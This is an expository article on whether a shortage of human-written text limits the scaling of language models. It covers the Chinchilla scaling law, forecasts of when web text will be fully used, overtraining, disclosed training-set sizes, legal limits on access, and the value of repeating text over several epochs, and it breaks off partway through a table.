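# Data scarcity as a limit on scaling language models, and how filtering, model-written text and model-made labels respond to it

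## Tokens, labels and scaling laws

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Developers make one by adjusting billions of internal numbers, its parameters, until the predictions fit a very large body of existing text. Much of the progress since 2020 came from using more parameters, more text, and more computing power (compute) to fit the parameters to the text. Data scarcity is the concern that developers will no longer be able to improve models this way, because people write new text far more slowly than chip makers add compute. How far the concern is justified depends on how much a shortage of text harms a model's performance, which researchers can estimate with a fitted formula, and on whether other kinds of training data can make up for the shortage.

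### What raw text already contains

Before training, software cuts text into tokens. A token may be a whole short word, a fragment of a long one or a punctuation mark. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) that an English token averages about 0.8 words, or four bytes of plain text. A 100,000-word novel is therefore about 125,000 tokens.

Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, teaches the model to predict the next token. Given the first five words of "The capital of Peru is Lima", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make "Lima" more probable. No one has to label "Lima" as the right answer, because the sentence already contains it. The same is true at every position, so a document of a thousand tokens provides roughly a thousand training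 examples with known answers, and the only work required is collecting and preparing the text.

The usual score for this exercise is the loss, and a lower loss is better. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers average it over text the model has not seen. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.30.

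### Four kinds of label

A model trained on raw text learns what usually comes next, which is not always what a user wants. On the web, a good itinerary may follow the question "What should I see in Lima in one day?", but so may a second question, a joke or a hotel advertisement. Nothing in the text marks the itinerary as the response to aim for, so a person or a model has to add that information, which is called a label.

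Labels come in several forms. A quality score rates a whole document. A guidebook's page on Lima might get 0.9 and a page stuffed with hotel keywords 0.1, and developers then keep the first for pretraining and drop the second. A demonstration is an example of the wanted output, such as a well-written itinerary. A preference marks one of two outputs as better, so a reader can compare two itineraries without having to write either. A pass or fail comes from an automatic check. If the user asked for exactly three sights, a simple program can count the sights in an itinerary, though it cannot tell whether the itinerary is good.

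In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used all four to build a family of models at the Allen Institute for AI, which released the training data along with the models. They trained a small classifier to score web pages, using chat transcripts and plain-language explanations as examples of good text and 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text as examples of bad text. The scores helped decide which pages to drop and which to repeat. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of the resulting mixture.

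The other three labels belong mainly to post-training, the later stage that makes a model do what its users want. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that training on demonstrations uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on pairs of a prompt and a response. Training on preferences comes next. The method in Olmo 3 trains directly on pairs of a chosen and a rejected response, whereas the older approach first builds a reward model, a second model that predicts human judgements. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a check grades each one, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Pretraining and post-training are not sharply separated. Between them, the Olmo 3 models trained on another 100 billion tokens of selected material, which deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning.

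Language models train on far fewer labelled examples than tokens of raw text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments followed the Olmo 3 procedure except for the reinforcement learning, reports 2.1 million demonstrations and 150,000 preference pairs, compared with trillions of tokens of raw text. The difference in time is smaller. Post-training took about nine of the roughly 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues needed for their first large reasoning model.

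Either a person or another model can write a demonstration or pick the better of two answers. Who makes these labels matters a good deal to an argument about scarcity, because the supply of human labels depends on paid hours of work, while the supply of model-made labels depends on compute.

### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured what text is worth by training more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the losses. Such a formula is a scaling law, and its use is practical: developers can forecast the loss of an expensive model from the losses of many cheap ones. This one carries the name of Chinchilla, the model that its authors built to test their results:

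L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens; the other letters are constants that the fit determines. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because language is never fully predictable. For example, after "I would like a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters to represent the patterns in the text, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on too little text.

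Raising N shrinks A/N^α towards zero but does not change B/D^β, so for a fixed amount of text the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^β, however large the model.

The original constants are not the best ones for putting numbers on this. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the constants fitted them poorly, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early, which the original authors confirmed. Their own fit is

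L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With these exponents, halving the data term takes between six and seven times as much text.

### Dividing a budget between parameters and text

A rule of thumb estimates training compute from N and D as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of elementary arithmetic operations. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the rule with a detailed count for six model sizes and found differences of at most 10%.

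Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 1 billion × 20 billion, or 1.2 × 10²⁰, operations. The table applies the refitted law to this model, then to larger models trained on the same 20 billion tokens, then to a model trained on ten times as much text.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (operations) | Loss from model size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
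| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 0.16 | 0.36 | 2.33 |
| 100 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.07 | 0.36 | 2.24 |
| 1 trillion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 0.03 | 0.36 | 2.21 |
| Unlimited | 20 billion | Unlimited | 0 | 0.36 | 2.17 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.16 | 0.15 | 2.13 |

On 20 billion tokens, no model reaches a loss below 2.17. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens reaches 2.13, using a tenth of the compute that the trillion-parameter model uses to reach 2.21. The middle rows probably understate the large models' losses. Besiroglu and colleagues left five of the original runs out of their main fit, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because their losses were far higher than the formula predicts. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens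 has only 0.2 tokens per parameter.

The best division of a fixed budget follows from the same formula. Since C ≈ 6ND, making N 1% larger means making D about 1% smaller. The first change lowers the model-size term by about α% of its value, and the second raises the data term by about β% of its value. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

In the refit, α and β are nearly equal, so the two shortfalls are also nearly equal at the optimum, as they are in the first and last rows of the table. Parameters and tokens should therefore both grow roughly with the square root of compute. With a hundred times the compute, the optimal model has about ten times the parameters and trains on about ten times the text.

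This advice differed greatly from that of Kaplan and colleagues, who in 2020 recommended answering a tenfold increase in compute with a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in compute would need little more than three times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own advice by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about the same compute as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that this compares only one pair of models at full scale.

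The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule has held up better than the first set of fitted constants, which implied a ratio of about 70; the refit gives about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in the original paper disagree with a standard formula by up to 15.2%. They reran the fit with three versions of the counts and got about 20 each time. However, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, note that the best ratio varies with the dataset and the training set-up.

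In practice, developers train on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, but a developer also pays every time somebody uses the model, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. Many therefore overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text than the ratio implies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, lists 214 tokens per parameter for Meta's Llama 3-70B and 554 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Among models that anyone can download, the ratio of training data to the parameters in use for each token has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Overtraining raises the demand for text above what the Chinchilla rule implies.

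### The scarcity argument in four premises

The Chinchilla law made it possible to quantify an old concern about running short of training data. Epoch AI recounts that in 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist used the law's fitted constants to suggest that developers might be "running out of data". Villalobos and colleagues developed the idea into a forecast. The strongest version of the argument has four premises.

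1. More compute needs more distinct text. A developer who wants the lowest loss from a larger budget has to enlarge D along with N. The text also has to be new, because the law assumes that the model sees each token only once, a point that Lovelace and colleagues make the start of their own work.
2. Compute grows faster than text. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the compute for a single training run grew at that pace, the best amount of text would grow by about 1.6 times a year. Villalobos and colleagues put the growth of text on the indexed web at 0 to 10% a year.
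3. The usable stock is finite and nearly used. The indexed web, the part that search engines list, holds a limited number of tokens, about 510 trillion by their estimate. Only part of that text is good enough to train on, and training sets have been growing by about 2.4 times a year.
4. Nothing can substitute for it. Repeated text, text that models write, and labels from people, models or automatic checks cannot do the work of new human text.

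If all four premises are true, B/D^β stops shrinking and extra compute helps only when it is used to train a larger model on the same text, as in the middle rows of the table. The conclusion needs every premise. If there were a good enough substitute, running out of text would make scaling more expensive but would not stop it. Villalobos and colleagues do not assert the last premise. They argue that text written by people cannot sustain scaling beyond this decade, but that model-written data, learning from other kinds of data and more efficient use of text might support further progress.

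The formula also cannot fully support the claim about substitutes. L measures how well a model predicts text, but training on demonstrations, preferences or passed checks can make a model more useful without lowering L. Even if a shortage of text did stop the loss from falling, we would need separate evidence that models' capabilities had also stopped improving.

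## The argument that text will run out

The second premise is that compute grows faster than text, and the third is that the usable stock of text is finite and nearly used. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, made the most detailed attempt to test these premises. They estimated how much text people have made public and how fast developers' needs are growing, and concluded that a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. Two years earlier, the same group had estimated that this would happen around 2024.

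### Counting the text on the web

The 2024 forecast considers three stocks of raw text. Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, holds about 130 trillion tokens. The indexed web holds about 510 trillion, and the whole web, including text that only logged-in users can see, holds about 3,100 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues based the forecast on the indexed web because they doubted that developers would train on private text at scale.

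The group estimated the size of the indexed web by measuring how often each of 100 words appears in a large sample of web pages and looking up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word appears on 2% of the sampled pages and Google reports 5 billion results, Google's index should hold about 250 billion pages. Estimates from the 100 words varied, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. At roughly 2,000 tokens a page, the median comes to about 510 trillion tokens.

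The count could be too high or too low. Earlier researchers applied the same method to the numbers on Google's ordinary search page, which are about half as large. But the sample may contain too much English. About 45% of Common Crawl pages are in English, while one observatory of languages on the internet puts the English share of the web at about 20%. If the observatory is right, the web could be up to 2.25 times as large as the estimate.

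The web's growth rate is harder to establish. Google's index has grown and shrunk over the past decade without a clear trend, although the number of internet users grows by about 1.8% a year and the number of Wikipedia pages by 2.6%. Villalobos and colleagues offer three explanations. Old pages may disappear about as fast as new ones appear, since between 2% and 16% of links break each year. Google may be keeping its index at a fixed size by dropping the least useful pages. Or the method may miss growth outside the West, where most new internet users live. Their estimate of 0 to 10% growth a year allows for all three. Separately, Epoch AI expects the indexed web to grow by 50% by 2030, or about 7% a year counting from 2024.

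### From raw text to usable text

Villalobos and colleagues adjust the 510 trillion raw tokens in two ways to estimate the usable stock. They assume that developers would keep only 10 to 40% of the text, because much of the web is spam, boilerplate or near-copies of other pages. They also raise the figure by a factor of two to five, because a model can learn from several passes over the same text.

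The middle of the first range is about 0.2 and the middle of the second about 3.2 (taking geometric means, since the ranges are ratios), so the usable stock is

510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.2 ≈ 330 trillion tokens

The published estimate is about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Multiplying 510 trillion by the low ends of the two ranges (0.1 and 2) gives 102 trillion, and multiplying it by the high ends (0.4 and 5) gives 1,020 trillion, which is almost the same interval.

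The 300 trillion figure is for "effective" tokens, equivalent to roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens that a model reads several times. The 100 trillion figure is therefore the right comparison for a training set without repeats.

### When demand reaches the stock

Villalobos and colleagues combine two forecasts of demand. One extends the past growth of training sets, a factor of about 2.4 a year. Meta trained Llama 3-70B on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024. At that growth rate, training sets would reach 300 trillion tokens 3.4 years later, in the autumn of 2027.

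The other forecast projects the compute of each year's largest training run and calculates how much text that run would need if the developer followed the Chinchilla law. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, training compute has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. Under the Chinchilla law, the optimal amount of text grows with the square root of compute, so it would grow by a factor of 2 to 2.2 each year.

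The combined forecast for full use, when one training set is as large as the effective stock, has a median of 2028 and an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. The next model can use the same text again, but the training set can no longer grow at the old rate.

Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips, so its current pace cannot last indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that the installed capacity of leading AI chips grows by a factor of 2.3 a year and that a single frontier training run occupies about 2.5% of it. A run's share can therefore grow at most 40-fold, which would take five to seven years at current rates. That is long enough for the pace to continue until the forecast date.

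The second premise holds for any reasonable choice among these numbers. The 2024 forecast used a growth rate for training sets of 2.4 times a year, *AI in 2030* gives a recent rate of 2.7, and Epoch AI gives 3.7 in its list of language models since 2010. All three are far above 10% a year, the top of the range for web text.

Because demand for text grows so fast, the size of the stock also has little effect on the date it runs out. If training sets grow 2.4 times a year, doubling the stock delays full use by less than ten months. The 90% interval for the stock, from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, corresponds to only 2.6 years. An error in the count of web pages therefore matters less than an error about future demand. Both forecasts assume that developers' demand for text will keep growing at its past rate. *AI in 2030* warns that this may change, because newer training methods can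 use more compute with much slower growth in human text.

### Why the forecast moved from 2024 to 2028

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues treated high-quality text as a separate and much smaller stock. They defined it as text that had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review or years of scrutiny by Wikipedia's editors. The best training sets of the time took about half their text from the web, 15 to 20% from books, 10 to 20% from scientific papers, and less than 10% each from code and news.

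The group then estimated the size of the sources that could not easily grow. About 170 million scientific papers at 6,000 words each contain a trillion words. Digitised books add between 0.6 and 1.8 trillion words, and public code adds the equivalent of between 0.3 and 4.2 trillion. The group assumed that these sources would continue to supply 30 to 50% of a good training set, so the whole set could reach about 9 trillion words, or 11 trillion tokens. By the median estimate, good text would run out in the middle of 2024 if training sets kept growing along their past trend, and at the beginning of 2024 if they grew with compute. For text of any quality, the corresponding dates were 2032 and 2040.

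Press reports often give this forecast a later date. Fortune (2024), for example, described it as a cutoff in 2026, but the paper's abstract said "likely before 2026", which made 2026 an outer limit.

Two findings from 2023 raised the estimate. First, carefully filtered web text can train a model better than curated sources can. Developers no longer had to keep books and papers at a fixed share of the mixture, so the small supply of those sources no longer limited the total, and the estimate of high-quality text rose fivefold. Second, models can be trained on the same text several times with little harm, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five. Together, the findings account for a 10- to 25-fold increase, most of the rise from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion.

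In April 2024, almost exactly when the 2022 forecast had predicted, Llama 3-70B's 15 trillion training tokens exceeded that forecast's estimate of the stock of high-quality text. Yet training sets kept growing. The forecast had correctly predicted how much text developers would want, but it was wrong about which text they could use. The 2024 forecast could fail in the same way, since it also depends on a judgement about how much of the web is worth keeping.

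### How much compute 300 trillion tokens can serve

The stock can also be expressed as a limit on compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on D tokens has D/20 parameters. Putting that into the rule C ≈ 6ND gives

C ≈ 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D²

For 300 trillion tokens, C is 0.3 × (3 × 10¹⁴)², or 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, and the model has 15 trillion parameters.

Villalobos and colleagues give a higher figure, 5 × 10²⁸, for the compute that the stock can support, because they use a training set of about 400 trillion tokens instead of 300 trillion. With that much text, the compute is 0.3 × (4 × 10¹⁴)², or 4.8 × 10²⁸. Compute rises with the square of the text, so a third more text supports nearly 80% more compute. Growth of the web could explain why the training set in 2028 is larger than the stock in 2024. At 10% a year, 300 trillion tokens would become about 440 trillion in four years.

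A separate Epoch AI analysis estimates that images, audio and video could triple the data available for training, raising the limit further. After allowing for uncertainty about quality and repetition, it estimates that the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens will be available by 2030, enough for training runs of between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² operations. The upper end depends on how much a model learns from a picture. Villalobos and colleagues count an image, or a second of video, as 30 tokens. They chose 30 because it lies between one estimate of the information in an image, about three tokens, and the hundreds of tokens that image software often uses to represent one. If training sets keep growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, tripling the data would delay its full use by about 15 months.

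Models could keep improving after the stock was fully used, because a developer could train ever larger models on the same 300 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues call this undertraining, and calculate that it could lower the loss by as much as a further hundredfold increase in compute would if text were unlimited. But it would take 100 to 1,000 times the compute, and the gains would level off after three to six years. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the group, told Fortune that if you hit such a limit, you "can't really scale up your models efficiently anymore".

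The refitted Chinchilla law predicts only small gains from scaling beyond 15 trillion parameters and 300 trillion training tokens. At that scale, making the model infinitely large would lower its loss by 0.013, and giving it unlimited text would lower it by 0.011. No model can remove the other 1.817. These estimates are uncertain because the law was fitted to training runs of at most 500 billion tokens each, and 300 trillion is 600 times as many.

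### Overtraining brings the date forward

The calculation so far assumes 20 tokens per parameter. Developers who overtrain use more tokens per parameter, so they use up the stock of text with a smaller model and less compute. The table applies C ≈ 6ND to three levels of overtraining and adds the years in which Villalobos and colleagues project the text will run out.

| Overtraining | Tokens per parameter | Parameters at 300 trillion tokens | Compute (operations) | Projected year of full use |
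|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 2028 |
| 5-fold | 100 | 3 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 2027 |
| 100-fold | 2,000 | 150 billion | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 2025 |

The same square-root relation explains the dates. With a fixed training budget, 5-fold overtraining multiplies the amount of training text by √5, or about 2.2, and 100-fold overtraining multiplies it by 10. If the compute-optimal training set grows by a factor of 2 to 2.2 each year, these increases equal about one and three years of growth, respectively.

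How far developers will overtrain depends on how much more customers use a model when its price falls or its quality improves. Villalobos and colleagues modelled a developer that maximises profit by choosing how to divide its compute between training a model and running it. If a 1% price cut raises use by 1.1%, the developer does best by staying close to the Chinchilla ratio. If it raises use by 2%, the best choice is about 5-fold overtraining. For 100-fold overtraining to be the best choice, use must respond even more strongly to price, and also more strongly to quality.

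The group chose these responses to illustrate the range and did not estimate them from sales. Its model also leaves out the cost of gathering text. If text became scarce and expensive, a developer would have a reason to overtrain less, which would delay the date again.

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model, comes close to the extreme case. Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens. It has 235 billion parameters but uses only about 22 billion for each token, which gives about 1,600 tokens per parameter in use, or 80 times the Chinchilla ratio. Counting all its parameters, the ratio is only about eight times Chinchilla's. The model still used far fewer than 300 trillion tokens, because its training took 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fiftieth of the compute in the last row of the table. Heavy overtraining uses up the stock of text early only if the largest training runs adopt it.

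### The training sets that developers have disclosed

Epoch AI's list of models makes it possible to compare the forecast with actual training sets up to August 2025.

| Model | Developer | Released | Tokens | Compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | Meta | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 7.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 15 trillion | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
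| Llama 4 Behemoth (preview) | Meta | April 2025 | 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 16 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University | August 2025 | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |

Between April 2024 and April 2025, the largest training set in the table grew from 15 trillion tokens to Qwen3's 36 trillion, matching the 2.4-fold annual growth that Villalobos and colleagues assumed. At that rate, it would reach 300 trillion in the autumn of 2027. The trend did not continue over the next few months, when Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5 both used less text than Qwen3.

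The 36 trillion tokens are about a third of the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens on which the estimate of the effective stock is based. The share of public human text used may be smaller, because such totals can include model-written text. Llama 4's 30 trillion also includes images. On this evidence, most of the stock is still unused, but training sets would soon reach the limit if they kept more than doubling each year.

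An estimate based on compute gives a slightly later date. Llama 4 Behemoth has the highest training compute in Epoch AI's list. 300 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, about 520 times Behemoth's compute. At current growth, compute would reach that level in around four years, in 2029. *AI in 2030* forecasts that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025. Even if Behemoth was the largest model of 2025, a model with 1,000 times its compute would need about 420 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio.

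Behemoth's training set was probably not the largest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose how much text they use to train their leading models, and outsiders can only estimate the compute. Public information therefore gives only a lower bound on how much text a well-funded company can collect, and it is not enough to determine how close the leading developers are to the limit in 2026.

Epoch AI's list gives 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025. This figure would change the assessment if it had been disclosed, but Epoch AI appears to have estimated it from compute. Dividing the listed 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations by six and by 150 trillion tokens gives 5.4 billion parameters, close to the roughly 5 billion that the model uses for each token. If some of the compute went into reinforcement learning, the token estimate is too high.

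### Text that exists but may be out of reach

A page can be on the indexed web and still be closed to developers. Many website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which pages to leave alone, though obeying it is voluntary. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains that supply common training sets. It found that between 2023 and 2024 these files had closed off about 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used cleaned-up version of Common Crawl, and about 28% of those from C4's most important and best-maintained sources. Websites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

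If training sets grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, losing 45% of the stock would mean developers use up the available text about eight months sooner. The loss of quality may matter more, because the owners of news sites and other actively maintained sources have more reason to block crawlers than the owners of abandoned pages. Blocking also affects new text more than old, since a developer that copied a site in 2022 may still have the copy.

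Copyright law restricts how developers obtain text as well as what they may do with it. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the company over its use of their books. In June 2025 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, ruled that training a model on the books was fair use, so it did not need the authors' permission. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But he did not excuse the company for downloading millions of pirated copies to build a permanent library, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million works. The trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, but it gave developers a reason to buy printed books and scan them.

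AI companies appear to be buying large numbers of used books. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are buying up used books in bulk"), from July 2026, reports single orders of between 1,000 and 1 million copies and a fivefold increase in booksellers' sales within months. Even a million different books of 100,000 words each would contain only about 125 billion tokens, or 0.35% of Qwen3's training set. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate of 48.5 million printed titles on Amazon, and scanning all of them would yield about 6 trillion tokens at that length. Buyers must therefore value the quality of the writing, or the legal safety of owning a copy, more than the volume.

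Licensing has a similar limit. Fortune reported in 2024 that AI companies were signing deals with Reddit and news outlets. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Reddit holds about 600 billion tokens of text, 0.2% of the effective stock. Even this may be far too high, because the daily numbers of posts and comments they cite imply about 5 billion tokens a year, not the 75 billion they state. Reddit is also part of the indexed web already. A licence protects a developer's access to text that the forecast has counted, but it adds no new text to the stock.

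Private text would add to the supply of training text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the part of the web that search engines cannot reach holds about 760 trillion tokens, based on the number of posts on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit and each site's share of web traffic. This is much less than their figure for the whole web implies, but they expect such estimates to be right only to within a factor of ten. Meta's messaging apps carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, or about 165 trillion tokens a year. Email could supply several hundred trillion tokens if a tenth of all emails are unique and contain 50 words on average.

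Even so, the group calculates that adding the closed platforms would delay a shortage by only a couple of years, and adding instant messages by less than another year. It also thinks developers are unlikely to get this text. A handful of competing companies control it, privacy law restricts its use, and a model trained on private messages might reveal them to strangers. Fortune nevertheless described growing pressure on companies to use emails and messages as public text runs short.

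Developers could also run short of text in their users' language long before they run short of text overall. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of the content on the web and that the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If that share applies to the indexed web, it contains less than 7 trillion tokens of Chinese before any filtering, a fifth of what Alibaba used for Qwen3. The comparison is rough because both Google and Common Crawl may miss much of the Chinese web.

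### The "peak data" statements

Two well-known figures in the field have said that the limit has arrived. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024 that the field had reached "peak data". He argued that compute was still growing but that there is only one internet. A few weeks later Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said that AI training had used up "basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" in 2024, according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*.

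The disclosed training sets do not support Musk's statement as he worded it. At the end of 2024, the largest in the table had 18 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the distinct text that Villalobos and colleagues consider usable. Alibaba doubled that figure four months later. Musk may have meant that the leading companies had already collected all the text they could reach and thought worth using, but nobody outside those companies can check that. Public text is also not the sum of human knowledge, since it leaves out private messages, most printed books, and everything people know but have never written down.

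Sutskever's claim that the supply of text has peaked is easier to defend than the claim that it will run out. The supply of new web text seems to have levelled off, with growth of at most 10% a year. Developers can still enlarge their training sets for some time after a peak by collecting more of the existing text, as Meta and Alibaba did in 2025.

TRT World also reported that Andrew Duncan of the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for AI, said Musk's statement fitted a paper suggesting that public text could run out by 2026. In the 2024 forecast, 2026 is the early end of the 80% interval and 2028 is the median. If disclosed training sets had kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year after April 2025, the largest would have reached about 134 trillion tokens by October 2026, less than half of the effective stock.

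## Repeating a fixed stock of text

The first premise of the scarcity argument, that training with more compute requires more distinct text, relies on the Chinchilla law's assumption that a model sees every token once. But a developer with no new text left can train on the old text again. Researchers call each full pass through a training set an epoch, and until 2023 developers trained most large language models for only one. If a model learns nearly as much from later epochs as it would from new text, developers can keep increasing compute for some time without adding text.

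### What a repeated token is worth

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, to measure the value of repeating text. Some models went through their text as many as 1,500 times. In one set of experiments, the group fixed the model size and the total number of training tokens, and varied only how many of those tokens were distinct. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one of the same size that made a single pass over 178 billion tokens. On 19 language tasks, a model half that size did about as well with four passes over the same text as with new text, but its scores fell with further repetition.

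The group then replaced D in the Chinchilla law with an effective amount of data, D̂. This is the amount of new text that would do as much good as the repeated text:

D̂ = U(1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, so four epochs means R = 3. The constant R* determines how quickly repeats lose value. The formula assumes that each time a model sees a token, it learns a fixed fraction of the information it has not yet learned from that token, so each pass is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. The exponential is a smooth approximation to the sum of the resulting geometric series.

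Fitting the formula to 182 training runs gave R* = 15.39, which means that each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one. For four epochs,

D̂ = U(1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39))) ≈ 3.73U

Four passes over the same text are thus worth 3.73 passes over new text, or 93% of the full value. The table gives results for other numbers of passes.

| Epochs | Equivalent passes over new text | Value of the last pass |
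|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.73 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 7.81 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 10.58 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 15.17 | 0.08 |
| Unlimited | 16.39 | 0 |

However many times a model trains on U tokens of unique text, the training is worth at most one pass over U(1 + R*) tokens of new text, or 16.39 times the unique text. Getting close to this limit takes a lot of compute. Training for 40 epochs uses 40 times the compute of one epoch, but is worth only one pass over 15 times as much new text.

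The estimate of 300 trillion usable tokens starts from 100 trillion distinct tokens and already allows for three to four epochs. Repeating those tokens up to the ceiling would make them worth about 1,640 trillion distinct tokens. If training sets grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, this would delay full use of the stock by just under two years.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tried using computer code to make up for the shortage of text. Replacing up to half of the text with Python did not lower the average score on the language tasks. They conclude that a developer could double a training set with code and then repeat it four times, which would give eight times as many tokens with little loss of quality.

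These results apply to repeating a whole training set evenly. The group contrasts them with a 2022 experiment by Hernandez and colleagues, in which repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times significantly harmed the model. Developers who repeat only their best pages, as the Olmo 3 team did, can therefore repeat them fewer times than the table suggests.

### When another epoch raises the loss

An extra epoch can harm a model, although the formula for D̂ implies that it can at worst be useless. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained models for 44 epochs, the loss began to rise partway through. They left most runs of this kind out of their fit because they expected better training settings to prevent the rise.

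Training a model on the same text many times can cause overfitting. The model can improve its predictions of a repeated page by memorising details such as misspellings and phone numbers, which does not help it predict other pages. The risk is greater with a larger model, which can memorise more, and with a smaller training set, which has fewer pages to memorise.

Lovelace and colleagues add a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla law. In its simplest form, their law is

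L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

The third term counts repeated tokens as if they were new. The last term is the penalty, which grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. P is a constant, estimated at 0.023 for ordinary training settings. With no repeats, the penalty is zero and the formula is the Chinchilla law.

The table applies their fitted constants to a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens.

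| Epochs | Loss from limited text | Overfitting penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.03 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 3.36 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 3.27 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 3.36 |

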